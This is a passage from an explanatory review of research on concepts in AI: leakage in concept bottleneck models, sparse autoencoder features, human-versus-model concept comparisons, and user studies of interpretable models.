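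Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph affected the model's prediction of each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg, although the researchers warn that such maps may not suit these models. The training labels may be part of the cause. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network could then predict "black wings" correctly by recognizing a crow from its beak.

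Training the stages separately doesn't prevent leakage either, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that included neither. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both of the first network's questions was always no, so the second network should have been right only 50% of the time, but its accuracy was 69%. The scores reflected how much each digit looked like a 4 or a 5, so they carried some information about which digit it was.

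In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two. The true values of those two gave a score of 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999, so its values for the two named concepts must have included information about the third. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unnamed slot for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably represent that concept. Training the concept values to be uncorrelated also failed to stop this leakage.

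Users may draw mistaken conclusions about the world from the names of a model's concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from a concept called "increased tremors". A strong link between the concept's value and the diagnosis does not prove that tremors are strongly linked to the disease in the data, because the value may encode other information.

### Attempts to stop leakage

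One remedy is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Models were highly accurate when their second stage received the scores, but accuracy fell to nearly 50%, as it should, when that stage received only yes-or-no values. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, for example about a wing half hidden behind a branch. The researchers recovered some of this uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rounding the concepts each time. But if there are many concepts, even yes-or-no values can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts contained more information about the data than expected.

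In 2022, Havasi and colleagues instead used a side channel, which passes information from the picture directly to the second stage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes such a channel as a remedy for leakage, since the concepts no longer have to carry all the information needed for the answer. The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already noticed, is that the channel may also carry information about wings, so a user who corrects "has wings" can't be sure the correction will have its full effect.

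*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual training rewards each value for containing its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. The paper proposes models in which each value contains only what is needed to represent its concept.

Developers also need a way to detect leakage, because checking the accuracy of the concepts isn't enough. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the value for "young" contains the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify the person as male. The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones. If the first performs better, the difference is treated as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues,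 2025) uses mutual information instead. This measure worked on artificial data, but the choice of classifier affected its stability, so two teams could get different figures for the same model.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four kinds of concept-based model. It measured leakage as how much more information about the answer a model's predicted concepts contained than the true concepts did. A score of zero means no leakage.

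| Kind of model | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers rather than a single number, which leaves more room for other information. Their higher score is consistent with the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, although the comparison used only one training run per model.

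The energy-based model has the best score in the table, with almost no leakage, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The score is misleading because even if the model's value for "has wings" contains no leaked information, a user learns little from it about how the model reached its answer. A low leakage score is useful only if the concepts also affect the output.

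*In Defense of Information Leakage* points out that limiting a model to its named concepts can make it much less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. This is a fair reason to allow leakage if users only want the right answer. A radiologist who wants to understand or correct an x-ray's high grade has less use for the extra accuracy if she can't tell what information it comes from.

### Finding features in an ordinary network

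Most networks have no stage that represents named concepts, so researchers look for features in the network's intermediate values. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's values using a dictionary of learned features.

For a list of numbers *x* from inside the model, the autoencoder computes how active each feature is, *f*(*x*), and uses these activities to rebuild *x* as *x̂*. Training minimizes

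‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*(*x*)).

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*, and the second is a penalty that rises with the activity of the features, so only a few features are active for any one text. Austerweil and Griffiths's model of human learning also rebuilds objects from features, but it favours a small total number of features. In a sparse autoencoder, the researcher sets the total, and the penalty keeps down the number active at a time.

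The features come without names. Researchers usually name one by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a language model describe what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that this misses how the feature affects the model's output. Their example is a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in finance and business. When researchers increase its activity, the model writes more about war. Someone who knows both facts can work out that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

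The researchers compared descriptions of a feature based on inputs with descriptions based on the words the feature makes more likely. To test whether a description predicts what activates the feature, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test whether the description predicts the feature's effect, they boosted that feature and, separately, two random ones, and collected the resulting texts. Another language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

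The table shows how often descriptions passed for autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and for single neurons in a version of Meta's Llama-3.1.

| Description based on | Gemma-2, input test | Gemma-2, output test | Llama neurons, input test | Llama neurons, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Words the feature promotes | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
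| Both, plus the measured effect of boosting it | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |

This is fairly direct evidence on whether a concept is a mapping from inputs to an output. If a feature were only a function of its inputs, like a concept in Mitchell's definition, knowing which inputs activate it would be enough to describe it. But for the Llama neurons, descriptions that passed the input test 86% of the time did little better than chance on the output test. A person can know which text activates a feature without being able to predict how the feature affects the model's output. The mapping from the feature's activity to the model's output is closer to a role, because it describes what the feature does in the rest of the system.

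The two mappings sometimes agree. For one set of autoencoder features in Llama-3.1, descriptions based on inputs passed the output test 72% of the time, as often as descriptions from the best single method based on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of descriptions for 100 Gemma-2 features, where each description had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 of the features and had no clear relation for 13. For most of the others, one description was more general than the other, or the two covered different aspects of the feature. One feature, for example, was active in texts about political events and milestones but promoted words such as "days", "weeks" and "months".

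Researchers call a feature dead if no text in their collection activates it. In some Gemma-2 dictionaries, 29% of features were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 dead features, using the words those features promote. The prompts activated 9% of the features from one part of the network but 62% of those from another, so most of the second group had seemed dead only because the collection lacked the right text.

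### One network, several dictionaries

If sparse autoencoders found the model's own concepts, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for "make sure". The smallest dictionary was also worse at reconstructing the network's activations for texts containing such features, so it was missing information and not just describing the same things more broadly.

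A larger dictionary can combine features that a smaller one already has, as well as add missing ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of pictures of three kinds of shape in three colours. A small dictionary might have six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two for each picture. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per picture. The penalty on activity favours the larger dictionary's features, although "blue square" adds nothing new. By contrast, when a shop combines every lamp base with every shade, Austerweil and Griffiths's ideal learner describes the bases and shades separately.

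To test whether features in large dictionaries are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features. It represented each one with about four features from a new list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Most of these could be part of a person's concept of Einstein, but the last is about spelling, which is useful for predicting text.

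A language model given descriptions of the components chose the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the components accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, though they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

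People who learned the Martian cells in different orders also formed different features, so disagreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that the features are unlike human ones. But this disagreement does limit what a user can conclude from a feature list. If one researcher reports that a network has a concept of Einstein, another with a smaller dictionary might find only features for scientists and famous people.

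### Named concepts or learned ones

Named concepts let users understand the values a model assigns and dispute any they think are wrong. A radiologist can tell the model that there is no bone spur and see how that affects the grade. But someone has to label the training data with every concept, and the model's list contains only the concepts its designers thought of. A longer list reduces the risk of missing something important, but gives the user more to keep track of. Familiar names also make it harder to notice leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't describe.

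Learned features don't require labelled concepts, and researchers can look for them in a model that is already in use. They can also include things nobody thought to name, as AlphaZero's chess concepts did. But the user has to rely on descriptions that someone added later, and the concept she wants to ask about may not be there. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the 112 bird attributes from an ordinary network after training, they got 9% of the values wrong, compared with 3% for models trained on the attributes. Even where they could read an attribute from the network, they had no clear way to change it without changing something else.

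Named concepts suit tasks where a profession already has a standard list of them. Radiologists grade arthritis using bone spurs and joint space, so a model can be built to grade it from the same concepts. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a general language model might write about, so learned features are often the only practical choice for those models. Developers can test a named concept or a learned feature by changing its value and checking whether the output changes as its name suggests. Setting "has wings" to 1 for a bat shouldn't make a model classify it as a bird, and boosting a feature called "business competition" shouldn't make a model write about war.

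## Comparisons of human and machine concepts

Changing a model's "has wings" value tests one concept in one model. To compare human and machine concepts more generally, researchers give people and models the same items and measure how well their judgments agree. The level of agreement depends a lot on which judgment they ask for.

### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest method is to have people and a model rate how similar pairs of things are and then correlate their ratings, as Kawakita and colleagues did with colours. Researchers can also compare a model's embeddings without prompting it, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

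People use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by having participants pick which of three things fits least well with the others. Someone who sees a robin, a penguin and a hammer and picks the hammer has judged the robin and the penguin to be the most similar pair. If a sparrow replaces the hammer, the same person will probably pick the penguin.

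The other two measures concern categories. For typicality, people rate how good an example each item is of its category. For category boundaries, people and the model sort the same items into groups, and researchers compare the groupings, often using adjusted mutual information. This score is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they overlap only as much as expected by chance.

A model can agree with a person about category boundaries but not about typicality. Suppose both sort a robin, a sparrow, a duck, a penguin and a trout into birds and fish, and both put only the trout with the fish. They may still rank the birds differently by how typical each one is.

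| Bird | Person's typicality rating (1 to 7) | Similarity to "bird" in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 7 | 0.5 |
| Sparrow | 6 | 0.4 |
| Duck | 4 | 0.7 |
| Penguin | 2 | 0.6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.6, so a user who asks this model for a typical bird will expect a robin but may get a duck.

### Agreement on categories but not on typicality

Language models show a milder version of this pattern. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's 1970s experiments and McCloskey and Glucksberg's study. They took embeddings of these words from more than 40 models and sorted them into as many groups as there were human categories. They used k-means, an algorithm that searches for groups whose members lie close to a common centre.

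Every model matched the human categories better than chance. Adjusted mutual information averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best internal layer. Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The figure of 0.55 is somewhat inflated, because Shani and colleagues chose each model's best layer after seeing the results. No layer is the obvious choice. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that vision networks agreed best with people in the last layer for one type of network, but in the middle layers for another type trained on pictures with text.

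Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text by predicting the next word, as chatbots do. The layers that separated categories best matched people's ratings less closely than the embeddings that enter the model did.

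However, nobody asked these models which birds are typical, and a model's answers can be closer to people's than its embeddings are. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts pictures and text, similarities computed from embeddings correlated with human ones at 0.42, while similarities based on its odd-one-out choices correlated at 0.70. For Llama 3.1, which accepts only text, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.51. The way researchers extract embeddings also matters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extracted embeddings while models inferred which concept a prompt described, and reported that these embeddings predicted human judgments well.

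### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues also compared how people and models balance two aims, having few categories and keeping dissimilar things apart. They scored each grouping with

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × *D*.

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. If eight words form two groups of four, knowing a word's group halves the possibilities, which gives one bit. Four groups of two give two bits. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group, so it is high when groups contain dissimilar items. The weight *β* was 1, and a lower score is better.

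The models' groupings scored better than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people use less efficient concepts that preserve more meaning.

The comparison favours the models, though, because *D* is a distance between embeddings, which people don't have. K-means groups items to make this distance small, but Rosch's participants were not trying to do so. The result therefore adds little to the earlier finding that human categories differ from those k-means produces. A model's score also had no clear relation to its results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, so the benefit of this efficiency is uncertain.

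### The features behind the choices

Du and colleagues studied which features people and models use to judge similarity. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. More than 12,000 people had made choices for about 4.7 million of these sets. The researchers gave the same sets to GPT-3.5 as names with short descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures.

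They then looked for features that would explain the choices. Each object *i* gets a list *x*ᵢ of numbers, none below zero, that record how strongly it has each feature. The similarity of two objects is *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ, the sum of the products of their values. The probability that *k* is the odd one out is

*e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [*e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + *e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + *e*^(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)].

A program adjusts the numbers until the formula predicts the choices as well as it can. The researchers then name each feature by looking at the objects with the highest values for it.

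Suppose a strawberry and a banana each have a value of 1 for "food", and the strawberry and a fire engine each have a value of 1.5 for "red". The similarity is 1 for the two fruits, 2.25 for the two red things, and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The banana is then the odd one out with a probability of 72%. Without the feature "red", the fire engine becomes the most likely odd one out, at 58%.

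Du and colleagues found that people sometimes chose by colour where GPT-3.5 chose by a feature such as "protective". They kept 66 features for people and 66 for each model. Of these, 38 were common to people and both models, including features for animals, food and vehicles. Only people had separate features for white, red and black, while the models had some narrower features that people lacked, such as livestock and vegetables.

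The count of 38 depends on a loose standard, a correlation above 0.2, at which one feature may account for only 4% of the variation in the other. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's features and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. The features predicted 57% of GPT-3.5's choices, 63% of Gemini's and 64% of people's, compared with 33% for guessing. These percentages measure how well each set of features explains the choices it came from, not how often models and people agree.

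GPT-3.5's lack of colour features fits a broader finding in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people on properties such as emotion, but less on properties that involve the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's additional training on pictures.

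Networks that learn only from pictures rely more on visual properties than people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared people with VGG-16, a network trained to name the object in a photograph, and found 70 features for the network and 68 for people. The network's similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, but the network relied mainly on visual properties, while people relied mainly on what the objects are.

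These models are old. VGG-16 dates from 2014, and the versions of GPT-3.5 and Gemini that Du and colleagues used date from 2023. Shani and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 because they had no access to the embeddings. The odd-one-out task requires only a model's answers, so researchers could repeat it with any current model.

### Why agreement doesn't establish shared features

A person and a neural network can make the same choices using different features, as Mahner and colleagues found when they compared people with VGG-16. For example, both might pick the spoon as the odd one out among a cherry, a strawberry and a spoon, the person because it isn't a fruit and the network because it isn't red.

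Even complete agreement on similarity would not determine the features. Suppose a fire engine has the values (1, 0) for "red" and "round", a tennis ball has (0, 1) and a tomato has (1, 1). Someone could replace these features with "red plus round" and "red minus round", each divided by √2. The fire engine becomes (0.71, 0.71), the ball (0.71, −0.71) and the tomato (1.41, 0). The similarity between the fire engine and the ball is still 0, and the tomato's similarity to each of them is still 1. But hardly anyone has a concept of "red minus round". The rule against negative numbers excludes this particular replacement, which is one reason for having it, but the rule is an assumption about features that the choices can't confirm.

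People and networks may also process a picture in different steps but reach the same result. *MAME*, a study that used people's feedback to find altered pictures they couldn't tell apart, found that people agreed well with a network's high-level features but less well with its low-level ones.

### Thirteen uses of concepts

All four measures test how people and models sort or compare things, but people do much more with concepts. In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) lists thirteen uses of concepts that recur in psychology, research on animal minds and AI, with the concept of a zebra as her example. She does not claim that the list is complete.

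| Use | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorization | A thing | A concept | The new animal at the zoo is a zebra |
| Generalization | A concept and a new thing | Yes or no | A subspecies one has never seen is a zebra |
| Discrimination | A thing and two concepts | One or the other | It is a zebra and not a horse |
| Similarity | Two concepts | A degree | Zebras are more like horses than giraffes |
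| Grounding | A concept and an experience | A degree | The word goes with how zebras look and smell |
| Abstraction | Several things | A concept | Zebras share stripes, whatever their habitat |
| Learning | Data | A concept | A child learns "zebra" from picture books |
| Contextualization | A concept and a situation | A meaning | A "zebra crossing" contains no zebras |
| Communication | A concept and a listener | A concept | The word makes the listener think of zebras |
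| Inference | Knowledge | New knowledge | It is a zebra, so it eats plants |
| Composition | Several concepts and a rule | A concept | A horse with stripes |
| Analogy | Concepts from two domains | A relation | Zebras are to horses as wolves are to dogs |
| Revision | A concept and evidence | A changed concept | The okapi has stripes but isn't a zebra |

This list helps to assess Condry's claim that a concept is a function. A classifier is a single mapping from things to labels. It can categorize things, generalize to new ones and, with two labels, discriminate between them. Composition, analogy and revision are different because concepts are among their inputs. One can still describe revision as a mapping from an old concept and some evidence to a new concept, but people apply that mapping to the concept of a zebra and to many others, so it isn't itself the concept of a zebra.

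A classifier that outputs "horse" and "striped" has no built-in way to combine the two labels into a new concept, and if it calls an okapi a zebra, a developer has to retrain it. Combining concepts is also harder than Shani's example suggests. Rips's participants still called a bird a bird when it looked like an insect, so they would presumably call a horse painted with stripes a horse rather than a zebra, even though it is a horse with stripes.

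### Nine theories and one crowbar

Shani next compares ten branches of mathematics to see which suits these uses. Geometry, probability and information theory describe a concept by its own content, for example as a position in a space. Logic, graphs, algebra and category theory describe it by its relations. (Category theory studies mappings between structures, not psychological categories.) Dynamical systems, optimization and game theory treat concepts as the outcome of a process. For each framework, Shani judges which uses are a standard part of the mathematics and which need something extra.

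She then tested nine of the ten methods on human category data from the earlier study. Each method sorted the words into groups. The last column of the table gives the percentage of words in the right human category after the best possible matching of groups to categories. Three methods had an advantage because they learned from the human categories of other words.

| Framework | Uses it supports directly | Learned from human categories? | Words sorted correctly |
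|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Analogy, categorization, discrimination, learning, similarity | No | 60.7% |
| Probability | Contextualization, generalization, grounding, learning, revision | Yes | 80.1% |
| Information theory | Abstraction, communication, discrimination, learning | No | 53.8% |
| Logic | Abstraction, composition, discrimination, inference | Yes | 56.0% |
| Graphs | Categorization | No | 55.2% |
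| Algebra | Abstraction, composition | No | 39.4% |
| Category theory | Abstraction, analogy, composition | No | 24.9% |
| Dynamical systems | Contextualization, learning, revision | No | 54.1% |
| Optimization | Generalization, learning | Yes | 83.3% |
| Game theory | Communication | – | Not tested |

No framework directly supports more than five of the thirteen uses. By these ratings, geometry, probability and logic together cover every use except communication, which fits Shani's conclusion that a mathematics of concepts will have to combine several frameworks. But the ratings are her own, and another researcher might well give different ones.

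Shani also points out that, among the six methods that didn't learn from human categories, the two best use geometry and graphs, the frameworks she had rated as suited to categorization. This is weak support for her ratings. Two methods picked at random from six have a 1 in 15 chance of being the top two, and graphs beat dynamical systems by only about one percentage point. The methods also used different data and covered different numbers of words, from 569 to 952, and Shani warns against reading the scores as a ranking.

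The category theory method's score, the lowest, is relevant to the idea that a concept is its role. The method used WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". It grouped words with similar patterns of links, regardless of which words they were linked to. A robin and a trout can have matching positions in different branches of such a network, so words with equivalent roles may belong to different categories.

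The nine methods disagreed most about the word "crowbar", which people count as a carpenter's tool. The four methods that relied on embeddings grouped it with birds. The model had split the word into pieces, and averaging their embeddings made "crowbar" very similar to "crow", with a cosine similarity of 0.735. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "crowbar" were birds. The agreement among the four methods was not independent evidence, because they all used the same faulty input.

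### Whether concepts must come before values

A mismatch in concepts may also affect what AI systems do. Many researchers work on value alignment, which means building systems that act in line with human values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to share concepts before their values can be aligned. The paper reports no experiment.

In one example, a young child watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume and so thinks the tall glass contains more. The child and the adult may therefore disagree about which shares are fair, even if both want fair shares.

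Rane and colleagues also argue that fluent speech doesn't prove that a speaker has our concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and everything the linguist observes fits both. Rane and colleagues therefore want evidence of shared conceptual structure, not just of correct use of words. They suggest linking a model's words to pictures and other sensory input, and letting people and models correct misunderstandings as they talk.

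Complete agreement on concepts seems too strong a requirement. If an adult pours juice into two identical glasses, a child will accept the division as equal, even though the child judges it by height and the adult by volume. Quine's argument also applies to two people, yet they can still discuss rabbits. Rane and colleagues reply that people can assume more about each other because they have similar bodies and experiences. This is a good reason to test models more strictly than people, but it doesn't show that every concept must match before work on values can begin.

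People can share concepts without sharing values. A fraudster may understand trust as well as the victim does, and Rane and colleagues accept that people who conceive of the world in similar ways still disagree violently about values. It is also doubtful that people must agree on a concept like "fair" before they can agree on values, since they partly settle what they value by arguing about what the word covers. Rane and colleagues' argument does support a weaker claim, that a system has to apply a concept roughly as people would in the cases an instruction covers. If someone tells a car to stop for pedestrians, its concept of a pedestrian must include people who cross outside a crosswalk.

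### Whether closer agreement helps users

Developers can train a model to agree more with people. Muttenthaler (2025) notes in *Representational alignment of humans and machines for computer vision* that vision networks can match human accuracy and still represent objects quite differently from people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this difference by training one model to imitate people's similarity judgments, then using it to retrain existing vision models. The retrained models agreed more with people on both broad and fine distinctions, and did better on several other tasks, including some with pictures unlike those in their training data.

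These are improvements in the models' performance, and none of the comparisons tested whether users could predict a model's output better when its judgments were more like their own. They plausibly could, because a person might expect a network to confuse wolves with dogs but not to identify wolves by the snow behind them. But human-like mistakes are also harder for people to catch. A radiologist may find a program easy to understand and still get little help from it if it overlooks the same tumours she does.

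## Tests of whether people understand the models

Researchers have to watch people use a model to find out whether it helps them. These experiments measure at least four outcomes. If someone uses a program to price apartments, for example, researchers can test whether she can predict the program's price, whether she notices when that price is badly wrong, whether she makes better estimates with the program than alone, and whether she feels that she understands it. Condry seems to have had this feeling in mind when he wrote that people are more likely to "implicitly trust" output in a familiar form, but people can trust a program without being able to predict its output.

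### Fewer attributes and visible formulas

Condry advised authors to keep the number of attributes small. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of doing so in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone in an experiment saw the same facts about each apartment and the same price from the model, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

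In the first experiment, some participants had a model that predicted apartment prices from only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight features. About half of each group could see the model's formula, which in both cases added $350,000 for every bathroom. The rest saw only the predicted price. Another group had no model. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

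People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. People who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. That second comparison was unplanned, but the result recurred in the next experiment. Using fewer features therefore seems to help people predict a model whose formula they can see, while showing them a long formula may be worse than showing them none.

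However, the two-feature formula did not improve people's decisions. People with any of the models estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price. Those who saw the two-feature formula gave estimates no closer to the model's price than those who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not reliable in the second experiment.

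Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a large error. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, which was far too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The second experiment had the same result with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

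Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too focused on the numbers to notice the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, they tested this by showing some participants a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the formula did worse, as before. With it, estimates improved on average whether or not people could see the formula, and seeing it no longer made a significant difference. A hospital or bank would find this remedy harder to apply because, unlike the researchers, it would not already know which cases to flag.

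A visible formula can still help someone who is looking for errors. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading their own formula and seeing that it gave bathrooms too much weight. The participants read the same formula, but their task was to price a series of apartments.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model can be complex in ways other than having many attributes. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity using lists of rules much like the one about Aldo. The rules supposedly came from a program that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about food or disease. They had to work out what the program would recommend, whether it would agree with a given recommendation, or whether changing one fact about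 the alien would change the answer.

New concepts, which were names defined at the top of the list for combinations of conditions, slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each additional line added about 1 second. Repeating a condition in several lines made no reliable difference. The effect of length was statistically reliable in only one of the two settings. According to the paper's text, this was the one about meals, but its table of results indicates the one about medicines.

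People were 8 seconds faster with meals and 13 seconds faster with medicines when the rules spelled out a combination every time instead of naming it. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time by making the rules shorter. The result seems to conflict with the experiments on Metagol, where a name such as "parent" would help readers. The difference is probably that people already know what a parent is, whereas Lage's participants had to learn each name from its definition. They also had little chance to get used to the names, because each question was about a different alien. For designers, this suggests that a new term has to be useful many times before it saves more effort than it takes to learn.

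Complexity had no reliable effect on accuracy. But the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed the answers of only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others got too many practice questions wrong. People who can't follow such rules at all would be missing from the results. Even the remaining participants made more mistakes when they had to judge whether a change would alter the answer, which is what a rejected loan applicant usually wants to know.

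*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a smaller test in which compact rules also saved time. The researchers sent a survey to 70 students, who used rules about credit cards to make predictions for two cases. The students took less than half as long with the researchers' own compact rules as with rules from two older methods. The researchers chose the credit card data because it gave the smallest models, so the test provides little evidence about models with hundreds of rules.

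### How many concepts people can check

Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 attributes, too many for a person to check in every photograph. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested smaller sets of concepts on 125 people with little experience of machine learning. Participants looked at a picture of a scene and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. Each concept they ticked changed the scores of four possible scenes, and they had to say which scene the model would predict. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

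| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognized | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. For the three groups with concepts, the researchers calculated the last column by taking the scene with the highest score, given the concepts each person had ticked, rather than recording people's own guesses. They had chosen pictures for which the correct concepts always lead to the model's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. All the errors in those groups' results therefore come from failing to see a concept or seeing one that wasn't labelled. The doctors in Brooks's experiments had the same difficulty with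 signs of disease.

The concepts may have helped no more than the example pictures. If the groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point difference between 8 concepts and the examples has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants given the examples also took less time, although they had nothing to tick.

The researchers then showed participants how many of the model's answers an explanation could account for with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which number they preferred. Most chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. More than half preferred 16 or 32, although people given that many concepts recognized a smaller share of them. The chart showed how accuracy increased with more concepts but not how many concepts a person would miss, so participants' preferences are a poor guide to how many concepts they can use.

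Some concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the answer they are supposed to explain. For ten randomly chosen scenes, the researchers took the five most important concepts in each explanation, and every scene had at least one that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", all five were harder, including "toilet" and "shower". The program may therefore be better at recognizing bathrooms than toilets, though a user would naturally think that it recognized the bathroom by its toilet.

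### Why longer rules can seem more believable

People work faster with short rules, but they don't necessarily find them more plausible. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports experiments in which people compared a short rule with a long one and said which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell, while the long one used its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores. The rules in a pair usually applied to about the same number of cases and were about equally accurate.

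In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgments about rules on four subjects. They tended to prefer the longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, but length made no reliable difference for rules about traffic accidents and films.

In a well-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most participants (85%) thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the description resemble Linda more, and people judge probability by resemblance. In the same way, an extra condition might make a rule about poisonous mushrooms more convincing.

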